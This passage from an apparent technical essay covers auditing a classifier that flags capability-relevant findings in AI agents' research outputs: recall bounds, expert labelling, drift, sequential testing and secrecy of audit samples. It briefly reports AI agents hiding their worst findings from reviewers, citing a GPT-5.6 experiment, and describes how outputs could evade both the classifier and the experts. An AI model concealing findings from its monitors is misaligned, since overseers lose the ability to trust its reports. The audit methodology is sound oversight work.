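When experts disagree about what the criterion means, the laboratory can report a separate estimate for each defensible reading. Suppose they disagree about whether to count a saving that the agent measured only on a tiny model. If such savings don't count, the experts confirm 165 flagged outputs and find no misses in the sample, so estimated recall is 100%, with a lower bound of 53%. If they do count, the experts confirm 195 and find one miss, so estimated recall is 80%, with a lower bound of 46%. The two bounds are close, so the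 dispute matters less here than the size of the sample. If they had been far apart, the codebook would have needed another rule. The laboratory can calculate both estimates only if the experts record their reasons as well as their grades.

Adjudication is a good way to resolve disagreements caused by carelessness or missing expertise. But once the experts have read the sample, neither an adjudicator nor a vote should settle a dispute about what counts as capability-relevant.

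### Whether people can judge these outputs at all

All these remedies assume that a careful expert can recognise a capability-relevant finding. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) give reasons to doubt this in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. They worry that AI agents could produce safety research that looks convincing but is wrong, even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. They call a task "crisp" if experts can verify the answer, as with a mathematical proof, and "fuzzy" if reasonable experts may disagree about it. People do some fuzzy tasks well, such as recognising a bus in a photograph. On others, which they call hard to supervise, human judgment is systematically flawed, as when judging what an experiment on one model implies about the safety of another.

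People will probably have more trouble with agents' errors than with human ones. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the remaining errors tend to be those that people don't notice. Agents also make strange mistakes, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. They produce so much work that reviewers feel pressure to hurry, and agents may eventually use arguments that no human can follow. Because the agents share training data and the human reviewers share biases, many pieces of research can be wrong in the same way.

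Some of this applies less to an audit for capability relevance. Bowkis and colleagues say that capabilities research usually has clear measurements, which is one reason they think alignment is harder to automate. If an agent's method might cut training costs by 20%, engineers can train a small model with and without it. This takes some computing time, but it makes part of the grading straightforward. The interpretability report that suggests a cheaper design in its appendix is harder to grade, since someone would have to build the design to test it. Random sampling also limits the experts' workload, because they read 400 outputs however many the agents produce.

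Training agents to write convincing reports gives them no particular reason to disguise capability findings. But if the laboratory penalised agents for flagged outputs, training would favour descriptions that neither the classifier nor the experts recognise as capability findings. The laboratory should therefore keep both flags and audit results out of its agents' training.

Shared blind spots do more damage. Suppose that, besides the 49 misses in the running example, the unflagged set contains 200 findings that no expert would recognise. The experts could read all 19,400 outputs, find the 49 and report a recall of 79%, when the true recall was 42%. They would all agree, wrongly, that the other 200 were not findings. Cortes and Lawrence point out that consistency doesn't imply correctness, since two committees that chose papers by counting references would always agree. The audit's upper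 bound therefore covers only the kinds of miss that experts can recognise at least some of the time, and reading more outputs doesn't extend it to the rest.

The chance that experts overlook misses weakens a good audit result much more than a bad one. If the experts find ten misses in 400 outputs and engineers confirm that the methods work, the classifier is clearly failing, even if the experts overlooked others. If they find none, the laboratory still has to find out how often its experts overlook misses.

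Bowkis and colleagues discuss some ways to improve human judgment, including better training for reviewers and the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and then revise their own. They think these measures probably won't be enough for the hardest tasks. They see more promise in splitting a hard judgment into easier ones, as a codebook does when it asks separately about effect and novelty. This helps only if each part is easier to judge than the whole, which they regard as an open question.

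Expert ratings can be tested against outcomes as well as against other experts' ratings. Saebo and colleagues gave AI agents demonstrations of software flaws and measured how often the agents could turn them into working attacks. With demonstrations that experts had put in the most dangerous category, one model's successes rose from 15 of 27 tasks to 26. With those rated one level lower, they rose only from 14 of 24 to 17. The ratings were therefore informative, even though pairs of experts had given the same rating only about half the time. The evidence from NeurIPS is less encouraging. Among papers accepted in 2014, reviewers' scores had no significant correlation with citations seven years later, although scores did predict citations among rejected papers. Reviewers may therefore be better at dismissing weak work than at recognising which good work will matter. However, citations are a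 crude measure of influence and provide little evidence of effects on capabilities.

A laboratory could run a similar test using 50 of its old findings that engineers later used to build better models and 50 that they tried and dropped. It would remove the dates and names and mix the findings into an audit, where reviewers who hadn't worked on those projects would grade them like any other output. The result would show how often experts recognise findings that turned out to matter, but the test would leave out findings whose value nobody ever noticed.

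## Reporting the result and acting on it

Once the experts have labelled the sample, the laboratory needs to report the result in enough detail for someone else to check it, and then act on it. Suppose the experts in the running example confirm one miss among the 400 sampled outputs. A model report could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Criterion | Codebook version 2; a moderate or major finding counts; fixed before the draw |
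| Sampling frame | 20,000 outputs from 20,350 jobs; the other 350 jobs crashed at launch and left nothing |
| Classifier | Version 4, one threshold all quarter; 600 outputs flagged, 19,400 unflagged |
| Sampling rates | All 600 flagged outputs; a simple random sample of 400 unflagged ones (2.1%), with the size fixed in advance and the seed taken from a lottery draw |
| Labelling | One expert per output, with the full run but no score or flag status; a second expert checked every reported miss |
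| Counts | Flagged: 180 relevant, 40 of them major. Sample: two reported misses, one confirmed (moderate), none unresolved |
| Estimate | About 49 misses; recall 79% |
| 95% upper bound | 229 misses, so recall is at least 44% (one-sided, Clopper-Pearson) |
| Assumptions | Experts recognise findings equally well in both sets, which nobody tested this quarter. If they recognise 90% of flagged findings and 70% of unflagged ones, recall is at least 38% |
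| Not covered | Findings that left no trace in any output or log |
| Action | Find the cause of the miss and search for similar outputs, as the rule for one miss requires |

Readers can recompute the bound from the counts and the sampling rates. They need the rates to scale up the one miss, which represents 48.5 outputs here but could represent 184 in a stratified sample. The report gives the estimate and the bound as numbers of misses and as recall, not as a "margin of 5%", because people misread margins. Levine gives the example of a poll that puts a candidate at 52% of 10 million voters, plus or minus 5%. The margin is 5% of the electorate, or 500,000 voters, but it can be misread as 5% of the candidate's supporters, or 260,000.

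Describing the method also lets readers disagree with the conclusion. When METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February, it found that a survey of how people used the company's models provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. A reader who had seen only the headline result could not have raised those objections.

### Rules set before the draw

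A recall estimate doesn't settle whether the classifier is good enough. As Dimm notes about legal searches, that depends on what is at stake and what more searching would cost. The laboratory should make this decision before the draw, when nobody knows whose work a miss would embarrass. The rules below are one possibility. The last three columns show how often each result would occur if the classifier's true recall were 95%, 79% or 50%:

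| Misses in 400 | Action | 95% recall | 79% recall | 50% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Carry on | 83% | 36% | 2% |
| 1 | Find the cause and search for similar outputs | 16% | 37% | 9% |
| 2 | Also lower the flagging threshold | 1% | 19% | 17% |
| 3 or more | Also stop releasing outputs that no person has read | 0.1% | 8% | 72% |

A single major miss could count as three misses. Only four of the 49 misses in the running example are major, so a sample will rarely contain one.

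The rules use counts because the bound is too weak to act on. Even a sample of 400 with no misses only supports a claim of at least 55% recall, so a rule that required proof of 80% would stop release every quarter, however good the classifier was. But counts give experts a reason to argue about a single label. Dimm warns that calling one borderline document irrelevant can reverse a zero-miss test. Because that test samples only discarded documents, any change in how reviewers interpret relevance also pushes the result in one direction. A written rule for borderline cases helps, as does mixing in flagged outputs.

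### After a miss

A miss changes the estimate, and engineers can also examine it to find out why the classifier didn't flag it. If the classifier scored it just below the threshold, lowering the threshold will catch others like it. If the classifier received only the first 20 pages and the finding was in an appendix, the engineers need to fix the input. If the classifier received the appendix and still scored the output close to zero, it needs new training examples, because a threshold low enough to catch the miss would flag almost everything.

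The search for similar outputs can begin in the same project. If the within-project correlation (ρ) is 0.2, as in the earlier example, each of the project's other nine outputs has about a 20% chance of being a miss. Reading all nine takes four and a half hours and should turn up nearly two more misses, whereas finding one by random sampling took 200 hours. Levine similarly suggests that lawyers expand their keywords using relevant documents the keywords missed. The extra misses don't count toward the estimate because they aren't part of the random sample, but the laboratory can now decide whether to restrict or release them.

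Engineers should add the misses to the classifier's training data, but they can't then use the same misses to measure the new version, since it may have memorised them. Suppose they retrain on the one miss and run the new version on the same 400 outputs. It flags the miss, the other 399 are irrelevant, and estimated recall rises from 79% to 100%, even if the new version still misses the other 48 findings outside the sample. The same problem arises if the engineers keep the miss out of the training data but use it to decide what to fix. To measure the new version, they need a fresh random sample of the outputs it leaves unflagged.

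### Pooling several quarters

Repeating the audit can support stronger claims. If four quarterly audits of 400 outputs each find no misses, the experts have read 1,600 outputs, and the bound solves

(1 − p)^1,600 = 0.05

This gives an elusion rate of 0.19%, or about 36 misses a quarter. With 180 confirmed findings each quarter, recall is at least 83%, compared with 55% from a single audit.

The 83% figure holds for the year as a whole. The experts read the same share of each quarter's list, so the four audits together give an upper bound of about 145 misses for the year, alongside 720 confirmed findings, however the misses were spread over the year. But all 145 could have occurred in the last quarter, which would put that quarter's recall at 55%. The laboratory can claim 83% for the current quarter or the next one only by assuming that the agents, their topics and the classifier stay much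 the same.

Four clean audits are also unlikely unless the classifier is very good. With 49 misses a quarter, all four would be clean less than 2% of the time. In a more typical year, the audits would find four misses, which gives an estimated recall of 79% and a lower bound of 62%, still much better than the lower bound of 44% from one audit with one miss.

The assumption of stability is hard to maintain when AI changes quickly. According to *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), for example, Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's finding that the company is improving its models at around twice the earlier rate. A laboratory that gives its agents each new model could have different agents every quarter. They might work on new topics or describe their findings in words new to the classifier. Statisticians call this change over time drift.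 The codebook also adds some drift, because it defines novelty relative to what was public when the quarter began.

Suppose the classifier missed ten findings in each of the first three quarters, and a new model in the fourth raised that to 100. Recall would fall from 95% to 64%, but the fourth audit would have a 12% chance of finding no misses. In that case, the pooled result would be a recall of 83% or more. Smaller changes are even harder to detect. If misses doubled from 49 to 98, the expected number in the sample would rise from one to two, and about 40% of samples would contain no more than one.

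The laboratory must therefore look for drift in statistics based on larger counts, such as the share of outputs flagged, precision, and the mix of topics. It can also score a fixed set of old findings with each new version of the classifier, though this can't reveal a problem with new kinds of finding. If any of these measures changes markedly, or the laboratory updates the classifier, it should start a new pool and report the current quarter's bound on its own.

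### Looking before the end

If a laboratory repeats its audits and stops as soon as the numbers look good, as it will be tempted to do, it is more likely to pass a classifier that should fail. Suppose it wants to show that recall is at least 50%, which requires its experts to read 320 outputs without finding a miss. They find one, so they read on to about 510 outputs, where an ordinary test would allow one miss. If they find another, they continue to about 680, and so on. Each test has a 5% risk of passing a classifier that is just below the limit. With five chances, the risk is about 12%, and with enough chances it approaches certainty. Dimm makes the same point about legal tests, two of which can each be valid alone but not in combination.

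The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% risk among the planned looks. With four quarterly looks at 1.25% each, the first clean audit supports a recall of 46% instead of 55%, and four clean audits support 77% instead of 83%.

Sequential methods let the laboratory look at the result after every output, without fixing the number of looks in advance. They can be understood as a bet. Someone starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the elusion rate is 0.93% or higher, which corresponds to recall below 50%. Each irrelevant output increases the bettor's money by 0.74%, and each miss reduces it by 79%. If the rate is exactly 0.93%, these gains and losses balance on average, and if it is higher, the bettor tends to lose. In either case, by Ville's inequality, the chance that the $1 ever grows to $20 is at most one in twenty. The laboratory can therefore check the balance whenever it likes, and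 claim a recall of at least 50% if the balance reaches $20.

This takes about 410 clean readings instead of 320, and each miss adds about 210 more. In return, an unlucky miss no longer ends the audit. With 49 misses a quarter, a fixed test of 320 readings passes 44% of the time. At that rate, the bettor almost always reaches $20 eventually, after about 870 readings on average, or a little over two quarters' work. If we run a similar bet against every possible rate and keep the rates whose bettors haven't yet reached $20, we get a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with one after each reading. With at least 95% probability, all of the intervals contain the true rate.

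Drift is still a problem with a sequential bound. If the bettor carries the balance from one quarter to the next and reaches $20, the rate must have been below 0.93% for at least part of that time, but it may have risen since.

### One exceptional finding

All these numbers are counts of findings, but most of the harm could come from a single finding. An unflagged output that describes a way to train models at a hundredth of the current cost would add only 0.005 percentage points to the elusion rate. A random sample of 400 has a 2% chance of including it. For a 95% chance, the experts would have to read 18,430 outputs, which would take 9,200 hours. A laboratory could therefore run excellent audits for ten years and still miss it.

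Findings can be weighted by severity, but the estimate then depends heavily on whether the audit samples the one exceptional output. If a moderate finding counts as 1 point and a major one as 10, the classifier caught 540 points and missed 85, so its weighted recall is 86%. Counting the missed exceptional finding as 1,000 points lowers weighted recall to 33%. The weighted estimate is right on average but unhelpful in any single audit. In 98% of audits, the sample leaves out the exceptional output. In the other 2%, that output counts as 48,500 points and puts weighted recall at about 1%.

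An upper bound on missed harm is no more useful either. A clean sample, meaning one with no misses, still allows up to 145 misses among the unflagged outputs. Any of them could be exceptional, so the bound is 145 times the largest possible weight, and it isn't finite because the codebook's top grade has no upper limit. Even for ordinary major findings, of which the experts confirmed 40, a clean sample shows only that recall is at least 22%.

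Targeted search is more promising because a finding of that size may leave other traces. An experiment might show an implausibly large gain, or many agents might start copying one method. A second AI model could rank the unflagged outputs by how much harm they might do, and experts could read the top 100 in 50 hours. Those 100 then form a separate stratum that has been read in full, and the random sample covers the rest.

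The laboratory can test this search by planting invented reports of exceptional findings. If the search catches all 20 planted reports, it would probably catch at least 86% of reports like them. But the next exceptional finding may be unlike any that people thought to plant. The agents may also be most likely to hide the worst findings, as GPT-5.6 did in the experiment by Kezin and colleagues.

Recall still matters for such findings, even though the sample won't catch them. If agents make one exceptional finding a year and the classifier catches 79% of them, it will miss one about every five years. At 55% recall, it will miss one about every two years. This assumes that the classifier recognises exceptional findings as often as ordinary ones, which an audit of ordinary findings can't show. If a laboratory thinks one leak would be intolerable, it shouldn't release unread outputs, whatever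 its audits find.

### Who may read the sample

Every expert who finds a miss learns something the laboratory may want to keep secret. The audit exposes few additional findings. In the running example, the experts learn about 180 findings from the flagged outputs and one more from the sample. But the auditors can't know in advance which of the 400 sampled outputs contains that finding, so they have to protect them all equally.

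Findings could also leak from an outside auditor. METR (2026) reports that attackers, apparently looking for access to advanced AI models, probed its systems in May. At around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a database that was meant to hold only data from non-sensitive models but also contained some sensitive data. METR believes that nobody took any of the data. An unflagged set has the same weakness, because it contains the sensitive outputs that nobody has recognised.

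Limiting the number of readers reduces leaks. Conjecture keeps a written list of who knows each secret and has one coordinator with access to all of them. METR (2026) describes its own precautions, which include using codenames for unreleased models, even in conversations where everyone knows which model is meant, and keeping a log of slips and near-misses. In an audit, though, an expert who can't open other projects won't notice when three minor findings from different projects combine into a major one, so someone like Conjecture's coordinator needs access to all the projects.

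Secrecy also limits what outsiders can check, as in METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. Anthropic gave METR data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let it interview staff, then made the redactions described earlier. METR had negotiated the right to say that material was redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The redactions didn't stop METR from disagreeing with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

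These rights vary between reviews. Anthropic could veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though it didn't use that right or redact anything. An audit report should state such terms at the top, because readers can't otherwise tell whether the company had the power to block the result.

People disagree about whether this arrangement is good enough. Anthropic (2026) defends it in *An update on independent evaluators*, arguing that evaluators should see some safety evidence on the public's behalf because it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. Three weeks earlier, Cotra (2026) had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much evidence as they can, because otherwise nobody can tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one.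 Cotra, who works at METR, accepts that redactions make full transparency impossible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, prefers a redacted report to none but wants the US Congress to see the full version. Anthropic refused a British parliamentary committee's request for the unredacted report.

An elusion audit should need far fewer redactions than METR's assessment, where the sensitive evidence included the measurements themselves. Nothing in the report above would help another developer build a better model, so the laboratory could publish all of it and withhold only the outputs. Outsiders would then have to trust the labels, unless an independent expert re-read some of the outputs. Because re-reading takes time, the expert might check only a sample. If the expert checked 60 of the 400 outputs at random and agreed with every label, about 18 of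 the other 340 labels could still be wrong, and each overlooked miss would represent 48.5 outputs.
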